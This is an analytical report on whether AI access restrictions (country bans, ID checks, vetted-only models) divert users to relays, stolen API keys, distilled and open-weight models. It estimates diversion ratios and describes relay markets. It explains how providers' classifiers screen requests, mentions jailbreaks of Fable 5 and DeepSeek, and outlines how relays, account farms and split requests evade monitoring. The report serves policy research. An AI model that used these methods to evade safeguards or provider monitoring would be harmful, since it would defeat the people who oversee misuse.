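# Do access restrictions on frontier AI models push capabilities into unmonitored channels?

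## What is restricted, and what can a provider see?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They can write and run software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build the strongest ones, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Access restrictions are rules, set by companies or governments, that limit who can use these models. For example, companies refuse customers in some countries, ask some users for a passport, and reserve certain models for organisations they have vetted. The usual aim is to keep dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, away from people who would misuse them. Restrictions on China are also meant to protect an American lead. The worry is that people who are shut out will find another way to get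 access that the developer cannot monitor.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer, or a cloud company working with the developer, controls. Most people send it requests through a website or phone app, either free or on a monthly subscription. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model, and pay by the amount of text processed. An API key, a long secret string, identifies the account to charge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. In every case, the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can read a request, refuse it, keep a record of it, or switch the whole model off.

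An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A person with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing how they use it, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may do some monitoring, but a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or run the model themselves.

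### The restrictions and their dates

Country bans are the broadest restriction. By September 2025, companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, and OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic enforces its ban mainly at sign-up. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), users must provide a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. They must also get past geoblocking, which rejects connections from the banned country.

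A Chinese company can get around a ban based on location by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap, on paper, on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to a business anywhere in the world if firms based in unsupported regions own more than half of it, whether outright or through other companies. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models. Unlike a location ban, this rule requires a provider to know who owns its customer, which a phone number doesn't show.

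In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would need a government-issued ID from a supported country to use certain future models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. OpenAI has since added business documents and, on request, a selfie. According to its help page, *API Organization Verification*, applicants who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts only particular models and programmes. Anthropic followed in April 2026 with a photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds. Anthropic requires the check only for "a few use cases", according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, so customers who are not prompted do not have to show a document.

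The narrowest restriction reserves a model for approved users. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity, in April 2026 with about 50 partners and then added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, has fewer. Anthropic kept the arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (2026), released on 9 November, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Anthropic therefore restricts a set of the model's abilities and sells the rest of the model to the public.

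### Company policy or law?

Sources disagree about who imposes the restrictions on China. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency payments and does not specialize in export law, states in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that "the U.S. government bars users and companies in China" from tools like Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic describes the ban as its own decision. It cites national security as its reason for not offering commercial access in China in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and it introduced the 2025 ownership rule by changing its terms of service.

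The legal record supports Anthropic's version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software used over the internet. It held that such use is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that a bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

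For 18 days in June 2026, though, the government did restrict access to two models by law. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement covered use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. No export control had applied to access to these models before then, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown called a licence requirement of that reach unprecedented, and one Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June the government exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for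 Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter that Cyber Security News quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. This affects a Chinese laboratory training its own model on rented machines, but the rule does not mention people in China who subscribe to a hosted model such as Claude. The rule also deleted the export classification for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster explain in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That classification came from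 a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced. Lawyers at Wiley judge, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that the older position on hosted software is now narrower but still stands.

As of December 2026, the ban on ordinary Chinese users of Claude appears to be company policy that the US government approves of. Someone in China who gets around it breaks Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic's main sanction is to close the account. Other laws may apply, for instance if the person pays with a stolen card. Qian reports that AI services without official registration are illegal in China, though small operators mostly go unpunished.

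### Three layers of monitoring

Provider monitoring is a developer's effort to detect and stop misuse of its service. It uses the content of requests, patterns across accounts, and the identity of users.

Content screening is the most immediate of these. Anthropic describes its version in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange as it happens. If a request or an answer looks like harmful cybersecurity work, the classifier blocks it, notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the blocking threshold still obtains only harmless material. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks afterwards. None of this requires knowing who the user is. But a request to find the flaws in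 a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, and Anthropic's classifiers block such ambiguous requests for everyone on Fable. Letting the owner through requires knowing something about who is asking, which is why Mythos has an application form.

Other misuse cannot be detected from any single request. The standard example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any office worker might send that prompt, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is collecting training data. The provider finds such campaigns by linking accounts through identical phrasing, synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

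The identity layer covers attribution, which means tying a request to a real person or organisation. ID checks are only one source for it. Anthropic says that it traced accounts in one distillation campaign to specific researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and that request metadata in another campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a rival laboratory. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these attributions. If they are right, a false account does not guarantee anonymity. Yet when the June order arrived, Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and had to cut off every customer, including Americans. Investigators with weeks of traffic can sometimes work out who is behind an account, but at the moment of a request the provider often has little more than a card number and an internet address.

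### What survives in each channel

People blocked by a restriction have several alternatives to a direct account. They can use a relay, a third-party service that resells access to a restricted model through its own accounts. Relays are also called API proxies or shadow APIs, and Chinese users call them transfer stations. Relays get many of their accounts by account farming, which means creating or buying accounts in bulk under false or borrowed identities. A criminal can also steal a paying customer's API key. Or users can switch to a model distilled from the restricted one or to an open-weight model. The table shows what the restricted model's developer can still monitor in each case.

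| Channel | Content of requests | Patterns across accounts | Identity of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Visible | Visible | Visible, as far as the sign-up details are genuine |
| Relay | Visible, if the relay really forwards the request | Blurred: many users share an account, and one user's requests go out through many | Mostly lost: the address and account details are the relay's |
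| Stolen key | Visible | Partly visible: the thief's traffic mixes with the victim's | Misleading: the account details are the victim's |
| Distilled model | Lost, except while the copier is collecting outputs | Lost, with the same exception | Lost, with the same exception |
| Open-weight model | Lost | Lost | Lost |

As Qian describes it, a relay forwards the request to Anthropic's servers and passes back the answer, so Anthropic's classifiers still screen the text unless the relay secretly substitutes a cheaper model for Claude. Qian's claim that the relay operator, and not the American provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these users therefore seems too strong, and the relay row departs from it. A relay does remove the link to a person, and it removes most of a ban's effect because the operator can move its customers to a new account.

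Stolen keys are a more mixed case than the table shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account details pointed to the company the key was stolen from, but the requests still revealed one operator's aliases and working language to Anthropic's investigators, as well as a shop for stolen payment cards that the operator was building on the side. Three weeks is still a long time, since the same group needed only hours to get from first access to bulk data theft at one software company.

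### Access diffusion and capability diffusion

Access diffusion means that more people get to use an existing model. Capability diffusion means that other models become able to do what the restricted one does. A relay or a stolen key spreads only access, and the provider can end it by closing the account, at least until the user finds another. A distilled model keeps working even after the provider closes every account used to collect its training data. One channel can spread both access and capability. Anthropic found a single relay network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

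A restriction may slow one kind of diffusion without affecting the other. The June suspension cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. But when Anthropic tested the behaviour that had alarmed the government, it found that many weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial incentive to report this, but it named the models, so others can test the claim. If the finding holds, that ability had spread before the order arrived, and the suspension withheld only whatever else Fable 5 could do.

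Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, rival laboratories will learn less from Claude even though just as many people use it, through relays or otherwise. Anthropic's stated reasons for its ban on China include preventing distillation as well as military and intelligence use of Claude, and the ban could achieve one of these aims without the other. Counting relay customers would measure how far access has spread, but not how soon a model outside Anthropic's control will be able to do the same work.

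## How would we tell slowing from rerouting?

Nobody in the debate claims that access restrictions keep everyone out. When Anthropic extended its China ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad, it acknowledged that firms from banned countries were still using Claude, for example through foreign subsidiaries. Qian, who doubts that such bans work, accepts that they raise the cost of access. People disagree about how many users get around the restrictions and how much more harm those users can do where the developer can't see them. Others expect most restrictions to fail eventually and care mainly about what people do in the meantime.

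### Buying time

Anthropic argues for restrictions in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It says the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thinks tighter chip controls and an end to illicit distillation could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, China would not match a much stronger American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have "critical breathing room" to set the rules for such systems.

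Defenders can also use a head start. Anthropic cites Mythos Preview, the model it gave to its Glasswing partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker who gets an equally good model a year later should find fewer bugs left. Anthropic also expects a wide lead to ease the pressure on laboratories to skip safety tests. But the lead of 12 to 24 months is a forecast by a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories in question. The forecast also combines the effects of chip controls and access restrictions, so it doesn't measure what access restrictions achieve alone.

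In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry mainly about terrorists, and think it implausible that AI companies could keep their secrets from a rival superpower. They want AI companies to check who their customers are, which would let a virologist with a legitimate need use abilities that the company withholds from new, anonymous accounts. They expect the checks to deter some bad actors and to make bans harder to evade, because someone banned for trying to trick a model past its safeguards would have to pass an identity check before trying again. They don't expect any single barrier to hold, so they combine identity checks with content filters, refusal training and monitoring. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say that it "gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience."

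### Breeding evasion

Qian argues that bans fail to keep users out because blocking access raises its cost, which creates a business for anyone who can lower it. The Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, gave rise to an industry selling virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is. Qian says every check that American AI companies added has likewise produced a service to defeat it. When a provider bans an account, the relay's suppliers can set up a replacement within hours.

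Relays hide who is asking, so someone planning an attack could split the work into innocent-looking pieces and send them through several relay accounts. That pattern is much harder to spot than ordinary spam. Qian adds that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a programmer in China who only wants a better coding tool. The programmers' money keeps the relays in business, so a terrorist wouldn't have to build anything.

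Anthropic's experience supports part of Qian's claim that blocking "rarely stops determined users." Anthropic says of the relay networks it has found, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." But Qian studied the market through its public traces and informal conversations, and so describes the people who got through. The claim is also nearly true by definition, because we would rarely call someone determined if they gave up when blocked. It leaves open how many of the people turned away are determined.

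### Using the delay

Helen Toner's argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) starts from how quickly AI gets cheaper. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier stays expensive, but the cost of reproducing a fixed ability falls fast once one model has it. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

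Toner calls the time between a restricted model and a widely available equivalent an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to build defences, such as helping power companies and other infrastructure providers rework their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents this as a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, whom she reads as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, though their own wording is milder. Toner also supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer, so both would restrict access for a while. They still disagree about how much effort should go into preventing the spread and how much into preparing for it.

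The argument for adaptation predates this exchange. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argued that limiting spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation altogether. They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models, malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and falling costs would force governments into ever harsher enforcement. Even successful nonproliferation would be dangerous, they argue, because if only a few companies have strong models, a flaw in one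 model exposes every product built on it, and a society that has relied on keeping models scarce is badly prepared when somebody leaks one.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that nonproliferation provides a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to use that time to strengthen their defences, though a few months is not long for a hospital. Toner admits that her own proposal has the same weakness, since its buffers may be too short for anyone to adapt if several new threats arrive within a few years.

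### The break-even point

Suppose that a company shuts N users out of a service it monitors. Let h_m be the harm that each of them would cause, on average, on the monitored service, and h_u the harm that each would cause in a less monitored channel. The diversion ratio, d, is the share of these users who turn to such a channel. Assume for now that the rest give up and cause no harm. Without the restriction, total harm is N × h_m. With it, total harm is d × N × h_u. The restriction therefore reduces harm only if

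d < h_m / h_u

In an illustrative case with 1,000 users, h_u is 1 and h_m is 0.4, so monitoring prevents 60% of the harm. If the company lets them keep access, they cause 400 units of harm. If it shuts them out and 300 reroute, harm falls to 300. If 500 reroute, harm rises to 500, even though the other half have given up entirely. The break-even point is a diversion ratio of 40%.

The result depends heavily on where people go. A relay that forwards requests to the real model leaves the developer's content screening partly in place. If that lowers the harm per rerouted user to 0.7, break-even rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, and the restriction that reroutes 500 people now reduces harm from 400 to 350 instead of increasing it. Some users may also move to a competitor that monitors just as well. They don't count as diverted, but if 200 of the 1,000 do this, they still cause 80 units of harm,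 which lowers break-even in the original example from 40% to 32%.

People who can't get the restricted model may have to settle for a weaker one, and then h_u can be lower than h_m. If an unmonitored user of the weaker model causes only 0.3 units of harm, the restriction reduces harm even if every user reroutes. Anthropic hopes to create this situation by stopping distillation. It lasts only until the substitutes improve, which is why Toner treats the gap as temporary. Once h_u returns to 1, break-even is 40% again. Qian's relays don't create even a temporary gap, because a customer whose relay is honest gets the restricted model itself.

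An average diversion ratio can also hide what malicious users do. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 users are malicious and, for simplicity, that they cause all of the harm, 40 units each on the monitored service and 100 each outside it. Malicious users have more reason to persist, so suppose that 80% of them reroute, compared with 10% of the others. Then 8 malicious users and 99 harmless ones reroute, which is about 11% of all users. A company that looked only at that figure would report a success, because it is far below the break-even point of 40%. But the diversion ratio among malicious users is 80%, and total harm doubles from 400 to 800 units.

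So we need to estimate the ratio among harmful users, and there is little evidence on it. One comparison of how models respond to misuse suggests that break-even could be very low. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. If harm depended only on compliance, break-even for users who moved from the American models to DeepSeek's would be 8/94, or about 9%. But a weaker model may comply without giving an attacker anything useful, so the true figure could be much higher.

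The formula also leaves out harms that don't come from the users' own requests. People who give up stop doing whatever good they were doing with the model. And Qian points out that criminals can reuse the faces collected to pass identity checks, for example to open fraudulent bank accounts in the names of people who have never used Claude.

### What criminologists know about displacement

Police forces face a similar problem. If they make burglary harder on one street, burglars may move to the next, which criminologists call displacement. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as better locks that make a particular crime harder or less rewarding. In 102 of the evaluations, researchers had looked for side effects. About 26% of the observations showed signs of displacement, and 27% showed signs of the opposite, a fall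 in crime beyond the places or targets protected. When displacement occurred, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating these counts as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded only whether evidence was "consistent with" displacement.

Later reviews had similar findings. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, called displacement "far from inevitable" and found that benefits to neighbouring areas were more likely. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot and also found that displacement was uncommon.

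One explanation is that many offenders are not very determined. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43% said they would look for another target after being thwarted, and some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. Moving elsewhere also takes effort, and burglars know less about the risks in an unfamiliar area. Some overestimate how far a crackdown reaches. All of this could apply to someone who doesn't know what a relay is and gives up when asked to verify their identity.

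Displacement may be greater with AI, however. Most of the research concerns crime that moves from one place to another, whereas a person who switches from a direct account to a relay is doing the same thing by a different method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Guerette and Bowers found 49 attempts to detect it, but judged that the evaluations were generally too poorly designed for a reliable estimate. One exception is a 2004 study by Bowers and colleagues. After a scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars began to get in more often through the front, though not immediately. Burglary in the area still fell substantially. To detect both effects, an evaluation had to continue beyond the first few weeks and count burglaries by every point of entry.

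Relays are also easy to find, since they advertise openly on Chinese shopping sites and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A customer needs to find a relay only once, whereas a burglar has to find a new house every time. Even if displacement is only partial here too, the restriction may not reduce harm. Criminologists call displacement malign when the new crimes are worse than the ones prevented, as would be the case if users did more harm when unmonitored. In the first calculation above, harm increased even though the restriction made half of the users quit.

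### Why counts of detected abuse can't settle it

AI companies regularly publish how many accounts they have banned or campaigns they have uncovered. These figures depend on both how much abuse there is and how much of it the company detects. Suppose that 1,000 accounts abuse a service in one year and the provider detects 20% of them, or 200. The next year, a stricter sign-up check cuts the number of abusive accounts to 600, but better tools detect half of them, or 300. The provider would report 50% more abusive accounts even though the actual number fell by 40%.

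A count of detected abuse can rise because abuse has grown or because detection has improved. Anthropic's February 2026 distillation report attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories and described such campaigns as growing in intensity. But Anthropic had also built new classifiers and tools for linking accounts, and it caught the campaign by one laboratory, MiniMax, while it was still running, which it said gave it "unprecedented visibility" into how such an operation works. Earlier operations may have been just as large and gone unnoticed. A fall in the count would be equally hard to interpret, because abusers might have stopped or moved to a relay that hides them better.

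People who give up are even harder to count. Someone who abandons a sign-up form leaves the same record whether they then lose interest, subscribe to a competitor, download an open-weight model or buy access from a relay. Relay operators see only the customers who arrive. To calculate a diversion ratio, a researcher would need to know how many people would have used the service without the restriction, which nobody can observe directly. Traffic data can also mislead. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that Chinese users are part of the reason. Qian acknowledges using Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. But Singapore is also a rich city full of technology companies, and the total doesn't separate local users from those connecting from China.

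The harm side of the formula is no easier to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, draws on news reports, so it contains the cases that journalists found and chose to cover.

Criminologists make up for the missing comparison by measuring crime before and after a police operation in the targeted area, the area around it, and a similar area that police left alone. An AI company could do something similar with identity checks. Anthropic's present checks are unsuitable because certain uses or signs of suspicious behaviour can trigger them, so the people who are checked differ from those who aren't. If a company introduced a check for randomly chosen groups of customers at different dates, it could compare how many people in each group left. It could then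 look for the leavers' habits of phrasing in traffic from suspected relays, and survey a sample of leavers about what they use now. This would give a reasonable estimate of how many people switched to other channels. The company would learn much less about malicious users, who might number ten in a thousand and are unlikely to answer a survey.

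## How do resale markets and account farms work, and have tighter controls shrunk them?

Relays have to advertise, so researchers can count them, buy from them and compare their prices, whereas people who give up on a restricted model leave little trace. Some relays make little effort to hide. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) reports that about six tenants of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. They take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

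### Who does what

The trade starts with account suppliers. Some farm accounts in bulk, and others sell the phone numbers and payment cards that new accounts need. Pool operators buy from these suppliers and combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into one pool. A relay sells access to the pool through a Chinese-language website, with billing and customer support. Resellers buy from relays wholesale and sell smaller amounts on shopping sites such as Taobao. The final customers include students, professors, freelance programmers, software companies, and laboratories that want training data.

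*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes much the same chain as Qian. Lenhard discovered the trade while working as an engineer on an AI gateway, a service that connects customers to many models, where abusers kept opening new accounts to collect free credit. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and that most people own one or two links, but Lenhard found many operators running both a pool and a relay.

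In either arrangement, the operator expects to lose accounts and replace them. When a provider closes one account, the pool's software sends the next request through another, and the customer may not notice. Closing accounts would put a relay out of business only if the provider closed them faster than suppliers could replace them, or made the replacements too expensive.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't control the whole supply either. Lenhard found pools that also held accounts for coding products built on the big companies' models. Some abusers also send requests through the customer-support chatbots of unrelated businesses. How easy this is depends on how carefully those businesses check their users.

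### Counting relays

The security firm Team Cymru has made the largest count of relays so far. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on a few hosts wouldn't remove many.

The researchers had kept searching, so the jump to 80,000 doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold. The number of servers also differs from the number of businesses, because one operator may run many servers and some servers may have no customers. Qian mentions programmers who built private relays to keep their data away from strangers. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, adds that companies typically use gateways of this kind to store repeated queries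 and cut their AI bills. Still, the software that most of these relays use clearly has a commercial following. Its GitHub page lists 26 sponsors, of which 15 sell model access through relays and two sell accounts.

The count could also be too low. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs, both by the same developer. Almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one of two other programs. If Team Cymru's scan mainly detected relays running the first two programs, it missed a large part of the market.

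Team Cymru also measured traffic in one cluster of 304 relays in the United States and saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong. Over eight days in late August, those addresses sent about 14 terabytes and received more than 7. The average of roughly 13 addresses per relay suggests many small services, although a whole company or university can share one address.

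Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. This imbalance could come from automated, large-scale querying or from ordinary coding tools, which resend the conversation and the relevant files with each request. The researchers could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not tell whether the users were distilling Claude or writing software.

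Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after an American company launched a new model. Chainalysis suggests that buyers wanted the new abilities quickly, but acknowledges that its data "cannot confirm the cause." If it is right, the ban delayed these buyers by only a few days. However, the payment data omits the other 60 relays, which took no cryptocurrency, and any payments through WeChat or Alipay, which don't appear on a blockchain. It also doesn't show which model buyers received.

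### What the buyers get

For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, bought access through relays and tested it. They first searched the published code for papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 of them through a relay. They then searched GitHub for those relays' web addresses and identified 17 relays that researchers had used in 187 papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

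They then tested eight models on each of three of the 17 relays, giving 24 relay-model combinations, or endpoints. They checked which model was answering by fingerprinting, which means sending a set of test questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints they had set up themselves. Of the 24 commercial endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model, but only weakly.

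That failure rate of nearly half overstates how often buyers got a cheap imitation. Four of the 11 failures involved DeepSeek models, which people in China can use without a relay. The other seven were among the 18 endpoints that advertised an American model. In four of those seven, the replies matched a newer or larger American model. One customer who ordered GPT-5-mini, for example, seems to have received GPT-5. Only three of the 18 endpoints matched a small Chinese open-weight model.

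Even those three are uncertain. Two of them were sold as GPT-5, but their fingerprints matched a Chinese model with only nine billion parameters. Yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, much better than Zhang and colleagues would expect from a model that small. The relays may have been using another strong model that the fingerprinting method couldn't recognise.

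A relay can also sell the right model but deliver worse performance. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three relays. All three fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the drop as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The effect varied by model, and GPT-5-mini bought through the same relays gave results consistent with the official version on 92% to 95% of the questions.

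A count of relays or their customers therefore overstates how far frontier capability has spread. Someone who pays for GPT-5 and gets a much weaker model has left the monitored service, but can't do everything that GPT-5 would allow. The size of the overstatement is unclear because the tests covered only three relays, between September and December 2025, and included no Claude models. The tests may also make the market look better than it is, since one relay openly sold some cheaper versions as distilled or degraded, and the researchers tested only the versions it labelled as official.

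Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality, so customers can't protect themselves by paying more. Customers are evidently worried, since some relays now display "model verification passed" badges and independent websites offer to test whether a relay supplies the model it advertises. If these tests become reliable, more buyers will get the model they paid for, and the ban will lose the unintended help it gets from relays that substitute other models.

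### Why restricted access is cheap

Resold access is usually cheaper than official access. If a ban works, resold access should cost more, because the seller has to pay the provider's price plus the cost of getting round the ban.

| Source | Date | Product | Price compared with the official pay-per-use price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | December 2025 | GPT-5 from three relays | 29% lower, the same, and 9% higher |
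| Qian | 2026 | Claude, usual price | 70–90% lower |
| Lenhard | June 2026 | The ten cheapest of 49 relays | 94–98% lower |

Lenhard gives the example of a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard's own figure of 13 cents seems to treat yuan as dollars.)

Most sellers don't pay the official price, so these prices don't prove that bans are useless. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly subscription with an allowance that would cost far more at pay-per-use rates, and a relay can divide one subscription among several customers. Sellers also buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. New accounts have come with $5 of free credit, so a farm with 1,000 accounts would have $5,000 of usage to sell.

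Fraud makes access even cheaper. Some suppliers use stolen cards, and others pay for an account, use it and then reverse the payment. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud. Relays can also save money by substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by overstating how much text a customer has used. Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit by selling customers' conversations as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is.

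A low resale price doesn't prove that a ban has no effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that a $200 subscription provides usage worth $2,000 at pay-per-use rates. Without a ban, a reseller would break even at 10 cents per dollar of usage. If a ban adds $100 per subscription for foreign cards, phone numbers and replacement accounts, the break-even price rises to 15 cents. The reseller's costs have risen by half, but a customer who pays the break-even price still pays 85% less than the official rate.

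The right comparison is therefore with what relays would charge without the ban, which nobody can observe. An American who uses a subscription's whole allowance also pays far less than the pay-per-use price, legally. Still, relay prices show that the ban hasn't made Claude unaffordable in China for anyone who can find a relay.

Some people would probably use relays even without a ban. Lenhard lists cheap access as one of the three main reasons for buying, alongside distillation and avoiding country restrictions. The ban did not divert customers who came for the discount, so counting every relay customer as a diverted user would exaggerate the diversion ratio. Providers could also shrink part of the market by changing what they sell, for example by ending free credit, without shutting out any more countries.

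Changes in price over time would be a better test of the restrictions' effect than the size of the discount. Qian reports that a dollar of Claude usage usually costs one yuan, or about 14 cents, but a single price can't show whether access has become more expensive or cheaper as the restrictions have tightened. It also doesn't show how much work a customer can do with a dollar's worth of credit.

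Account closures may have raised the real price without changing the advertised price. Providers charge much less for text that the same account has recently sent, which matters to programmers whose tools repeatedly send the same files. When a relay moves a customer to a different account, the customer loses the discount and uses up more credit on the same work.

### How suppliers responded to each control

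Suppliers responded to Anthropic's first sign-up checks by selling phone numbers and virtual cards. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards that draw on cryptocurrency. Some issuers did not ask for identity information or failed to check it properly, and a few advertised this. The cards can carry a Visa or Mastercard logo, which makes it hard for an AI company to learn who the holder is or where they live. Some issuers limit payments to certain vendors, and a strict limit might slow an account farm by forcing it to use more cards.

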